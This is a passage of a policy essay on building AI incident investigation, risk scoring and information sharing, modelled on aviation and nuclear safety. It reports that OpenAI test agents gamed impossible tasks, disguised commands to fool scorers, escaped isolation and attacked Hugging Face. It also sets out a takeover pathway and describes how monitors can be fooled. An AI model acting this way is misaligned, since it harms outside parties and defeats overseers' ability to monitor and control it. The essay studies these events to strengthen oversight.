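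The fairest comparison for the work by Wijk and colleagues is an NTSB preliminary report. They published 28 days after reaching their agreement, about as long as the NTSB usually takes to publish its first facts. Their work was impressively thorough for a preliminary report, but no one has the authority to write the final one.

### Finding a cause without a broken part

Investigators in Portland could examine the holes where the bolts should have been, but researchers can't usually trace a trained model's failure to a few of its numbers, because its behaviour comes from billions of them that training adjusted together. For a model, "cause" has to mean a condition without which the incident would not have happened, or would have been much less likely.

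By that definition the attack had several causes. Wijk and colleagues report that an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs in the test were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks had a reason to look for ways to cheat, and the search led many of them to the shared software service. The investigators also think the hacking filters, which OpenAI had switched off, would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. Another cause was that OpenAI's managers had restarted the tests on 7 July.

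An incident report should name causes that somebody can change, so "the model was misaligned" is as inadequate on its own as "pilot error". Choosing among those causes takes judgement, even when investigators have physical evidence. The NTSB's members, for example, split three to two over how much responsibility for the crash of TWA Flight 514 belonged to the crew and how much to the air traffic control system.

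AI investigators have a great advantage because they can run the same model again. For example, they could give 1,000 copies impossible tasks and another 1,000 solvable ones, keeping everything else the same. If, hypothetically, 40 copies in the first group and only 4 in the second tried to leave the test environment, the impossible tasks would be a likely cause. Investigators could use the same method to test whether restoring the filters or cutting off communication would have prevented the attack.

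Reruns are much less convincing when the event doesn't recur. If it never occurs in *n* independent runs, the upper limit on its true rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 runs without the event, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and among 30,000 that rate would mean about 30 escapes. Even one agent can matter, since a single agent set up the main message board that the others later used.

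A rerun also cannot recreate the whole event. Hugging Face has closed the security holes that the agents used. The agents also influenced one another on the message board, so a small early difference could lead to a very different outcome. A model might also recognise the rerun as a test and behave better. The agents' written reasoning helps investigators, much as a cockpit recording does. In the transcripts, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in partly to help the others. But a model's written reasons may not match the process that produced its actions.

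Even a perfect rerun would not explain why training produced a model that behaved this way. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers on a message board. Testing that idea would mean searching the training data for similar episodes, training a version of the model without them, and seeing whether the behaviour disappeared. Retraining a large model is expensive, and a cheaper experiment on a small model, or on only the last stage of training, might give a different result.

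### Preserving the evidence

Investigators can run these experiments only if the developer has kept the necessary material. The House bill that would let the government shut down dangerous models would also require companies to preserve forensic records, including a model's weights and the data recorded while it ran, according to Representative Lieu's office. That would help, but an investigator would also want the exact instructions the model was given, the configuration of the test environment, copies of the model saved earlier in training, the alerts from monitoring tools, and staff messages about those alerts.

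Keeping all of this for every run would be expensive, so a law could copy aviation's two-stage approach. Airliner recorders continuously overwrite old data, and a duty to preserve the data begins when something goes wrong. The lost recording in Portland shows the risk of overwriting too soon. AI developers may not discover an incident for weeks, so they would need to keep the logs of high-risk tests for months rather than hours.

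The law should also specify what a log must contain. OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, and the company told the investigators that reconstructing those times was not feasible in the time available. The investigators had to devise a method of estimating them, which they checked against 20 exact times. Crash investigators don't have to do this because an airliner's data recorder logs the times.

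### A standing board for AI

Without a permanent investigator, politicians and courts have tried to fill the gap. At the end of July, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called for a congressional inquiry. Senator Josh Hawley, who had already described the decision to keep testing as reckless, later opened one. He sent OpenAI 16 questions and demanded records by 1 October, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, an advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the case meritless.

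More congressional inquiries seem likely. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported in December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for the government to examine systemic failures as a basis for regulation. Congress can compel testimony, but a committee has few people who can analyse a thousand transcripts, and its members have to think about re-election. People are also unlikely to speak frankly to an investigator who called their decision reckless before seeing the records.

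Some proposals would create a more permanent body, in line with the independent investigations that CSET and GovAI recommend. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a review board for cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The similarly named "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" in a bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) appears in a section on testing models before release, which is a different job from investigating incidents.

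The United States has already tried such a board for cybersecurity. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the NTSB and made up of officials and experts from private companies. In 2024 the board published a severe report on Microsoft, finding that the company could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email. But the board had no subpoena power, and its private members worked in the industry they were judging. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating another Chinese campaign, against telephone companies. A president can't dissolve the NTSB as easily, because Congress created it by statute.

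A board that investigates AI incidents would therefore need to be established by law, with full-time staff and the power to enter premises, demand records and order that evidence be preserved. It should admit the developer as a party to an investigation, because only the developer's engineers understand its systems, but it should be able to restrict the developer's role, as the NTSB restricted Boeing's. The board's analysis, like the NTSB's, should be inadmissible in lawsuits.

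The board would have enough work. By May 2026, before the summer's break-ins, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Most would need only a short inquiry, so the board could reserve its full procedure for a few each year. It could also afford the computing. At the rate METR and Redwood used credits, 60 days of analysis would cost about $4 million. Investigators would be harder to find, for the same reason that examiners are scarce, so the board would probably have to hire organisations like METR for some cases.

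A more serious objection is that investigations are slow. The NTSB took nearly 18 months to explain the missing bolts, and in that time an AI developer may replace a model several times. A preliminary report within a month would help, as would issuing urgent recommendations before the inquiry ends, as the NTSB already does. The full investigation would still be worth doing, because a decision to restart a test without understanding the last alarm can recur with any model.

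The board would also need someone to respond to its recommendations. The FAA can turn an NTSB recommendation into a binding rule, but no US agency has comparable authority over AI developers. Until one does, Congress could require developers to respond publicly within 90 days. A company could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to give its reasons, which would be on the record if the same thing happened again.

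## Judging how close an event came to disaster

An investigation board that can examine only a few incidents a year in depth needs a way to choose them. The harm done is a poor guide, because some of the most alarming events hurt nobody. For reactors, the NRC uses a better guide, which is how likely an event was to damage the core. Its staff read the reports that plants send in and estimate this likelihood for the events that look serious.

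### The precursor programme

In nuclear safety, a precursor is an event that removed some of the barriers between normal operation and core damage. In 1978 a review group urged the NRC to analyse such events systematically. The agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The programme is still running.

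The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory check each licensee event report against a list of warning signs, such as a failed emergency generator, and screen out about 85 per cent of them. NRC analysts examine the rest. If they can't rule an event out with a quick check, they adjust a computer model of that plant to match what happened and calculate the risk. A second analyst reviews the work, and the plant has 30 days to comment on any event that qualifies as a precursor.

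The models rely on event trees, which are diagrams that start with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and split in two at each safeguard, with one branch if the safeguard works and one if it fails. Each path ends with the core either safe or damaged. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path that leads to damage, then add the results.

If a disturbance occurred, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that a plant in that position would have ended up with a damaged core. If equipment was out of order but nothing set off an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event is a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The NRC sets a higher threshold for reactor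 trips at some plants, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

Few events qualify as precursors. Nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for the year, including one from an inspection finding for which the plant had filed no event report.

| Event | What happened | Probability of core damage |
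|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | A fire disabled the emergency cooling systems | 0.4 |
| Rancho Seco, 1978 | Faulty instruments misled the operators, and a steam generator boiled dry | 0.3 |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Acid corroded the reactor's lid, and two other safety systems had faults | 0.006 |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | A relief valve stuck open | 0.001 |
| South Texas 1, 2024 | The plant lost outside power, and the reactor tripped | 0.000004 |

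The Browns Ferry fire began when an engineer used a candle to look for air leaks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains the figure of 0.4 for this fire as a 39 per cent chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment. The figure does not measure how often such fires happen.

An event with an important lesson can also rank low on a list like this. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, barely counts as significant, and dozens of other events on the NRC's list scored as high or higher.

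### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

The most recent significant precursor on that list is the corroded reactor lid that workers found at Davis-Besse in March 2002. A crack had probably been leaking coolant for six to eight years, and acid in the coolant had exposed about 16.5 square inches of the lid's inner lining. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the plant's condition had raised the chance of core damage by 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery.

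That figure also covers two other faults, which dated from the plant's construction and were discovered later in 2002 while it was shut. After a large leak, a reactor's pumps eventually have to recycle the spilled water, which collects in a pit called the sump. At Davis-Besse, unsuitable paint and other debris could have blocked the sump's screen, and debris that got through could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

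Most of the published figure comes from a single path through the event tree, which is short enough to follow by hand:

1. The corroded lid gives way and causes a large leak. The NRC put the chance of this at 0.03 over the year, compared with 5 in a million for a sound reactor.
2. The reactor shuts down and the pumps refill it from a tank, as designed. When the pumps switch to the sump, debris blocks the screen. The chance of this is 0.2.
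3. The pumps can't keep working with the reduced flow. The chance of this is 0.8.

Multiplying the three gives 0.0048, or about four-fifths of the total.

Taken separately, the faults look much less serious. The corroded lid scored above 1 in 10,000, the sump between a few in a million and about 5 in 100,000, and the pumps a few in a million. The corrosion made a large leak far more likely, and the sump fault made one much harder to survive.

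The figure of 6 in 1,000 is a rough estimate. Nobody had measured the cavity a year before its discovery, so the NRC asked experts to judge how big it had been and how fast it had grown. When the analysts varied their assumptions about the sump, the result ranged from about 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. But every result in that range is well above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the classification is more reliable than the estimate.

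### When barriers fail together

Suppose an event leaves only two barriers between a plant and disaster. The first fails 2 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. If the two are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't affect the chance that the other fails, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. This is 1 in 1,000, which just meets the threshold for a significant precursor.

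Now suppose whatever defeats the first barrier often damages the second, so the second fails half the time when the first does.

| Outcome | Independent barriers | Linked barriers |
|---|---|---|
| The first barrier holds | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The first fails and the second holds | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| Both fail | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |

The risk of disaster is ten times as high, although the first barrier is as reliable as before. Testing the two barriers on different days might not reveal the link either, because if the second barrier failed about 4 per cent of the time when the first was working, its overall failure rate would still be 5 per cent.

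Two pumps at a nuclear plant may share a power supply, or the same technician may have serviced both badly. NRC analysts also search the plant's other event reports for faults that overlapped in time, because a generator that is out for maintenance matters far more if its backup was later found to have been broken at the same time.

AI safeguards may be more likely than pumps to fail together. If an automated monitor and a human reviewer both read the same log, an agent that falsifies the log can defeat both, even though a company might count them as two barriers. A monitor built from the same model as the agents could share their blind spots, much as the AI readers of the Hugging Face transcripts tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint.

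Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which implies that severe incidents are inevitable over time in systems this complex. The three overlapping faults at Davis-Besse are the kind of combination the theory describes. Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards as though they were all independent would therefore make AI look safer than it is.

### A scale for the public

Because a probability of 6 in 1,000 means little to most people, governments use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) to tell the public how serious an event was. Experts developed it in 1990 under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. It has seven levels, each of which the IAEA describes as about ten times as severe as the one below, plus level 0 for events with no safety significance. The 2002 corrosion at Davis-Besse is rated level 3, Three Mile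 Island level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima level 7.

National officials rate an event by its effects on people and the environment, on the barriers that contain radiation, and on "defence in depth", the plant's successive layers of protection. The last criterion lets the scale cover near misses.

For the worst accidents, the INES level mainly reflects how much radioactive material escaped. INES levels are not probabilities, and officials can assign them without an event tree. The precursor programme estimates what might have happened, so it doesn't score Three Mile Island, because the core there was actually damaged.

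Officials also assign the level after the event. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) advises against using the scale to decide on an emergency response. Japan, for example, raised its rating of the Fukushima accident from 5 to 7 a month after the accident began, and an official deciding whether to evacuate a town can't wait that long.

A public severity scale for AI incidents would be much easier to build than a risk calculation, because it would need only agreed descriptions of each level. It could borrow the structure of INES and rate the harm to outsiders, the loss of control over agents or model weights, and the number of safeguards that failed. The Hugging Face attack would score higher on loss of control and failed safeguards than on harm to outsiders. Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications would probably score low on all three.

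Emergency staff would need a different scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes three severity classes and matches each to containment measures. If an AI system were deliberately undermining human control, the most drastic measures would include shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an existential outcome. For accidental losses of control, the preferred measures are automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock markets. Staff would have to choose a class within hours, on poor information, so it would be unwise to use that class later to tell the public how bad the incident had been.

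The US government has not yet chosen a scale of either kind. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA acknowledge that control incidents vary in severity, but they leave "Incident Severity Scores" to future work and ask each organisation to set up its own scoring until then. One developer could therefore put an incident in its most serious category when another would treat it as a routine fault, and a board picking the year's worst incidents would have to rescore them all.

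### What AI would need for a risk calculation

The NRC's calculation needs an agreed end point. Core damage is a convenient one because engineers can define it physically and it usually comes before any harm to the public.

AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews existing definitions of "loss of control" and finds no consensus that officials could act on. Definitions from defence, aviation and nuclear power did not settle the matter either, so the paper proposes its own three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Even with a shared definition, researchers would disagree about how an ordinary incident could become a catastrophe, and an event tree has to spell out each step between the two.

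The calculation also needs failure rates. The NRC can draw on decades of tests and event reports from dozens of similar reactors. AI developers could measure some rates themselves, such as how often agents escape from a sealed environment or how often a monitor misses misbehaviour that testers have planted. But these rates can change quickly when agents share what they learn, whereas a pump failure at one plant doesn't cause pumps at other plants to fail. OpenAI's agents shared their findings on their message board, so an escape rate measured on isolated agents would have been badly wrong within hours.

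AI systems also change faster than reactors. A reactor may run for decades with much the same equipment, so an old failure helps in estimating the risk of a new one. A developer may replace a model within months. The old failure rate could then be too high because the developer has fixed the flaw, or too low because the new model is better at finding other flaws.

These problems would be more manageable if analysts stopped the calculation earlier, as the NRC does. A reasonable end point for AI might be agents running where their developer can't see them or shut them down. Analysts could then ask how close an incident came to that point, and leave out the much more speculative steps from there to a global catastrophe.

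An analysis of the attack on Hugging Face would list the safeguards that failed or that OpenAI had switched off, and then those that remained, including Hugging Face's own detection system. Another reason the agents did not become a lasting problem may be that they were trying to do well on a test and had little reason to stay hidden afterwards. Nobody designed that as a safeguard or knows how often it would work.

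### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, wrote about it in a personal capacity in late August 2026. Cotra said that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

In a typical earlier case, a single agent rewrote a test so that it would pass, or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together on research projects that outlasted any one of them. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, but the same trick could mislead a person reading the log.

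Cotra argued that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. In Cotra's account, a takeover would come later, through several further steps, though some readers took the six-month estimate as a forecast of the takeover itself. The hidden agents would weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into their group. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents would gain control of the development of future AI. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems, which would allow the agents to seize power by force.

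The 50 per cent is a distance along this path, not a probability of reaching the end, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance. Turning it into a probability would require estimating the chance of each step. The path might have five steps: setting up the hidden operation, corrupting the monitoring, recruiting newer models, controlling the company's AI development and seizing power. Giving each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, yields about 33 per cent for the whole path, while giving each step 50 per cent yields about 3 per cent. No failure data exist to show which estimate is closer.

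People can also accept Cotra's facts but disagree about how close the event came to disaster. On a more sceptical reading, the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and cooperating and hiding information happened to help, which doesn't require a wish for power. OpenAI had also left a shared software service within the agents' reach, so the escape was partly due to a weak barrier that the company could strengthen. Cotra's reasons mostly concern what the agents were willing and able to do, while a precursor analysis would focus on which safeguards were left.

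Cotra's view still deserves attention because few people outside OpenAI have studied the transcripts as closely, though it is best treated as one expert's informed impression. An NRC analyst's result also depends on judgement, as the Davis-Besse case shows, but another analyst can alter an assumption in the model and see how much the result changes.

### Would the catastrophe resemble the near misses?

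All these methods assume that small failures provide evidence about large ones. Pessimists doubt this, because a capable, deceptive system might hide its small failures or cause a disaster unlike any of them. Cotra noted that the agents in July made little effort to hide from people, and feared that developers might not get another warning that clear.

Evidence from nuclear power somewhat supports this worry. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a review for the Department of Energy, contrasts the corrosion at Davis-Besse with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Damaged seals and falling foam on earlier shuttle flights were obvious warnings in hindsight, but the events that preceded the corrosion were much less obviously connected to it. Small events may also be a poor guide to the total risk. Just two of the 74 precursors at American plants between 2015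 and 2024 accounted for about 65 per cent of the combined risk.

Yet the damage to the reactor's lid at Davis-Besse, which was of a type the NRC had not foreseen, would have led to a familiar kind of accident. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the consequences of a hole there would have been no worse than those of pipe breaks it had already analysed. The same pumps and sump would have mattered in either case. Similarly, a deceptive AI system with an unforeseen plan would probably still need to obtain computing power and passwords, communicate, and avoid detection. Records of safeguards failing to prevent those steps are useful whatever the plan turns out to be.

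The same decade of precursors shows that repeated small failures can point to a weak safeguard. Problems with emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history. Both of the decade's most serious precursors began with a loss of outside power, which is when a plant needs those generators.

An AI regulator could look for such patterns by grouping incidents that share a cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a European rule for computer failures at financial firms, under which related incidents count together toward the threshold for reporting. With a similar rule for AI, ten minor escapes through the same flaw would count as one large incident.

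The reply is weaker when there are no failures to count, because an absence of failures is much poorer evidence that a safeguard is strong than repeated failures are that it is weak. A diesel generator doesn't run better because an inspector is watching, but a deceptive AI system might behave better whenever it suspected a test. Suppose a trustworthy model had a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without setting off an alarm, and a deceptive model that knew how to avoid alarms had the same chance. A year without alarms would then be no evidence about which kind of model the company had.

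Developers can reduce this problem by testing a monitor on misbehaviour they planted themselves, since the result doesn't depend on cooperation from the model they are worried about. Such tests measure how well the monitor catches tricks the testers thought of, but a more capable system may use others.

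## Sharing lessons among a few rival companies

If the same safeguard fails once at each of four companies, each may blame bad luck, but anyone who could see all four records would suspect the safeguard. Nuclear operators and airlines have set up ways to share what they learn, and AI developers have begun to copy them. But the leading AI developers are few and compete directly, and they often can't explain a failure without revealing how they built the model.

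### How nuclear plants review one another

INPO, which the power companies set up after Three Mile Island, sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each US nuclear plant about every two years. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the team includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches the operators handle emergencies in a simulator and judges the plant against standards that often exceed the NRC's. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments like these, and they took ideas back to their own plants.

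At the end of the visit, INPO privately gives the company's chief executive a rating from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced). The public never sees the rating, but other chief executives put pressure on those with weak plants. Claims Journal (2010) reported that all the chief executives must attend a meeting about the evaluations, where the heads of poorly performing plants explain their problems and how they plan to fix them. One executive said he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

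Insurance adds to the pressure. Many operators belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its customers, and let it read their evaluation reports at INPO's office. A company that kept ignoring INPO could lose its INPO membership and would then struggle to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never had to suspend a member.

INPO also reports on particular events and makes recommendations to other plants, as its executive Jeff Place explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). After workers found the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002, INPO sent the other plants a report that named Davis-Besse and described the weaknesses in its safety culture. It recommended that managers discuss the case and investigate any abnormal reading they couldn't readily explain. INPO's teams then reviewed what each plant had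 done, whereas before Three Mile Island nobody had checked whether operators knew about the stuck valve.

### Hostages of each other

The political scientist Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why power companies accepted such intrusive reviews. After Three Mile Island, their executives feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public and politicians against every plant. One careless company could ruin the rest, so they had a reason to inspect it and shame it into improving. INPO still works on this premise, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Germany's response to the Fukushima accident in Japan, which was to phase out its own reactors, supports the premise.

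Rees did not think peer pressure worked on its own. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect before the NRC shut it down in 1987. INPO then criticised the company's senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Companies listened to INPO partly because they feared the NRC, and AI developers have no regulator they fear as much.

The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that the industry founded INPO when it realised what the law meant. That is doubtful, because in 1979 an owner's contribution was capped at $5 million per reactor, far less than a reactor was worth. The cap is now more than $150 million, so the law probably gives owners more reason to cooperate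 today than it did then.

Most of the power companies also had a local monopoly in 1979, so they lost no customers by teaching a neighbour to run a reactor well. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, and INPO reports that the sharing continued, which suggests that a monopoly isn't essential. But electricity is the same whoever generates it, and members keep some cost and marketing data to themselves. They are also expected not to use what they learn through INPO for commercial advantage.

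New companies have been harder to persuade. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal programme for new types of reactor, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully. A company without a working reactor has less to lose from somebody else's accident, and it may see INPO as more bureaucracy.

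### Pooled flight data

Airlines pool their records through Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that the FAA and the industry started in 2007. More than 40 airlines contribute recordings from routine flights and reports from their employee reporting programmes. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data, and a board drawn from government and industry approves the subjects MITRE studies.

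Participants may use the data only to improve safety, and the FAA may not use it to punish anyone. An airline can compare its rate of badly judged landings, for example, with the industry average, but it can't look up a rival's rate.

One early study examined cockpit warnings that aircraft were too close to high ground near San Francisco Bay. Each airline could see only its own crews' warnings, but the pooled recordings showed a pattern across airlines, and the FAA changed routes in the area. In 1974, United and TWA had no such way to discover that their crews were misreading the same approach to Dulles.

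Airlines lose little by sharing this information because they compete mainly on price and routes. They also fly aircraft that other companies designed, and most power companies likewise run reactors they didn't design. An AI developer both builds and operates its systems, so reporting a failure also reveals information about its own product. Manufacturers have a worse record of sharing such information, as Babcock & Wilcox's silence about stuck relief valves in its reactors shows.

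### What a developer gains and loses by sharing

The attack on Hugging Face shows how closely safety lessons and trade secrets can be connected. OpenAI trained its agents to collaborate, which may be one reason they helped strangers on the message board. A rival would want to know exactly how that training worked if it was worried about its own agents, but also if it wanted better ones.

A simple model shows when sharing is in a company's interest. Let *d* be how much a warning would reduce a rival's chance of a serious accident. Let *L* be what that accident would cost the company giving the warning, through new restrictions and lost public trust, and *G* what it would gain in customers who left the rival. If the warning reveals secrets worth *K*, sharing pays when

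*d*(*L* − *G*) > *K*.

For a power company in 1979, *L* was very large, while *G* and *K* were close to zero. In an example with invented figures, an AI developer's warning would reduce a rival's risk of an accident by 2 percentage points. If an accident at the rival would cost the developer $5 billion and bring it $1 billion of new business, the warning is worth $80 million to the developer, and it should share unless the secrets this would reveal are worth more. If the new business would also be worth $5 billion, the developer gains nothing by sharing. This last case is plausible because many customers can switch from one AI model to another within days.

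The threat of regulation makes *L* larger, and the events of 2026 suggest the threat is real. The House shutdown bill that followed the Hugging Face attack would cover OpenAI's rivals too. But governments can also single out one company. Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 without shutting down the rest of the industry, and Airbus kept delivering aircraft after regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A developer known for caution might even expect stricter rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. AI companies therefore seem less dependent on one another than nuclear operators are, except perhaps in a disaster severe enough for governments to halt all frontier development.

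The model does not account for reciprocity. When there are only a few developers, each can notice more easily than in a large industry if another takes lessons without offering any, and can stop helping it.

### Six developers and two details

In a small industry, it is much harder to hide which company had an incident. If there were only six developers, readers could probably identify the company from a report that left out its name but mentioned that its agents escaped from a test on rented computers and that it postponed a product launch in March as a result.

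| Developer | Runs tests on rented computers | Postponed a launch in March |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No |
| E | Yes | No |
| F | No | No |

The first detail narrows the six developers to A, C and E, and the second leaves only C. Each detail looks harmless on its own, since half of the developers match the first and a third match the second. If two unrelated details in an ASRS report matched the same proportions of 600,000 pilots, about 100,000 pilots would match both.

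US competition agencies had a safe harbour for companies that exchanged statistics through a third party, until the Biden administration withdrew it. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none could supply more than a quarter of it, and the data had to be more than three months old. Six AI developers would only just meet the first condition. If one of them ran 40 per cent of all agents, a count of incidents weighted by use would fail the second. The third would have kept news of the May escapes at OpenAI from other developers until late August, well after the attack on Hugging Face.

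Companies can learn from one another without anonymity. The NRC's licensee event reports name the plant, and so did INPO's report on Davis-Besse. INPO keeps the ratings and details of its evaluations private, which protects frank criticism without hiding where an event took place. AI developers could do the same by naming the company in an incident notice but leaving out the names of its staff and reviewers' opinions of them.

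A report that names the company involved can also get a rival's attention. Justin Philip Flores said in a comment in CircleID that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that its models had attacked real targets in tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

### The Frontier Model Forum

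AI companies already have one private arrangement for sharing information, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists these as flaws that could compromise a model, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate one, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

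Recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, such as testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. The rule resembles INPO's restriction on commercial use, but it would be harder to enforce, because an engineer who learns why a rival's agents cooperated can't forget it when designing the next product.

By February 2026 the members had used the agreement to share information about security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum also planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. It reports that the exchanges have led to concrete improvements but gives few details. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how companies were using the agreement.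 The institute found no public sign that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shared incident information with other companies.

The agreement was not designed mainly for incidents. OpenAI's agents and their message board might have qualified as a capability of concern, since the forum's examples include model autonomy. But OpenAI had no obligation to tell anyone about them, and outsiders can't see whether it did.

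The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting. It warns that companies will hold back if sharing with one another triggers a duty to tell the government. The Forum's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the nuclear experience counts against it, because plants have kept sharing information even though this can lead to a federal report. When INPO finds a problem that federal rules require a plant to report, it tells the plant's managers, and if they don't report it, INPO must make sure that somebody does.

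### SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be broader and stricter. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting of the proposal for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) published the draft for comment on 4 August and cited ASRS as a precedent.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report incidents such as an AI system gaining access to someone else's system without permission, breaching confidential information, or probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be. They would also have to report some near misses and preserve the agents' instructions, actions and permissions. A company would have to report even if it had believed its test was a simulation, so the requirement would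 cover Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

The draft sets several deadlines:

- as soon as possible, tell the organisations affected;
- within 72 hours, tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive;
- within four business days, send SAFE a first confidential report;
- within 30 days, publish a preliminary account of the facts where appropriate;
- within 90 days, give an update on repairs.

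If these periods had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face, its first report would have been due on 24 July and its public account on 19 August. OpenAI announced its part sooner than that. SAFE would have helped more if its rule on near misses had applied in May.

The draft offers no formal safe harbour. According to Axios, the alliance is relying on cybersecurity companies' existing habit of sharing threat information, and a senior Nvidia security official reported "very little pushback". But those companies mostly describe attacks by other people, while SAFE would ask AI developers to describe attacks by their own agents, which could give plaintiffs valuable evidence. The developers with the most to report were also missing from the alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) noted that Anthropic,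 Google and OpenAI had not joined.

Accascina, the pilot who reported a garbled radio call to ASRS, supports SAFE but objects that it has no neutral public body like NASA at its centre. Under SAFE, governments could only observe. Accascina also fears that members would keep the lessons to themselves, and proposes that reports stay confidential while lessons become public by default. Any exception would need a written reason and a time limit, and the company that had the incident could not approve the exception alone.

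In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. The deadlines bind nobody until the alliance adopts a final text and a leading developer signs it.

### A mutual insurer

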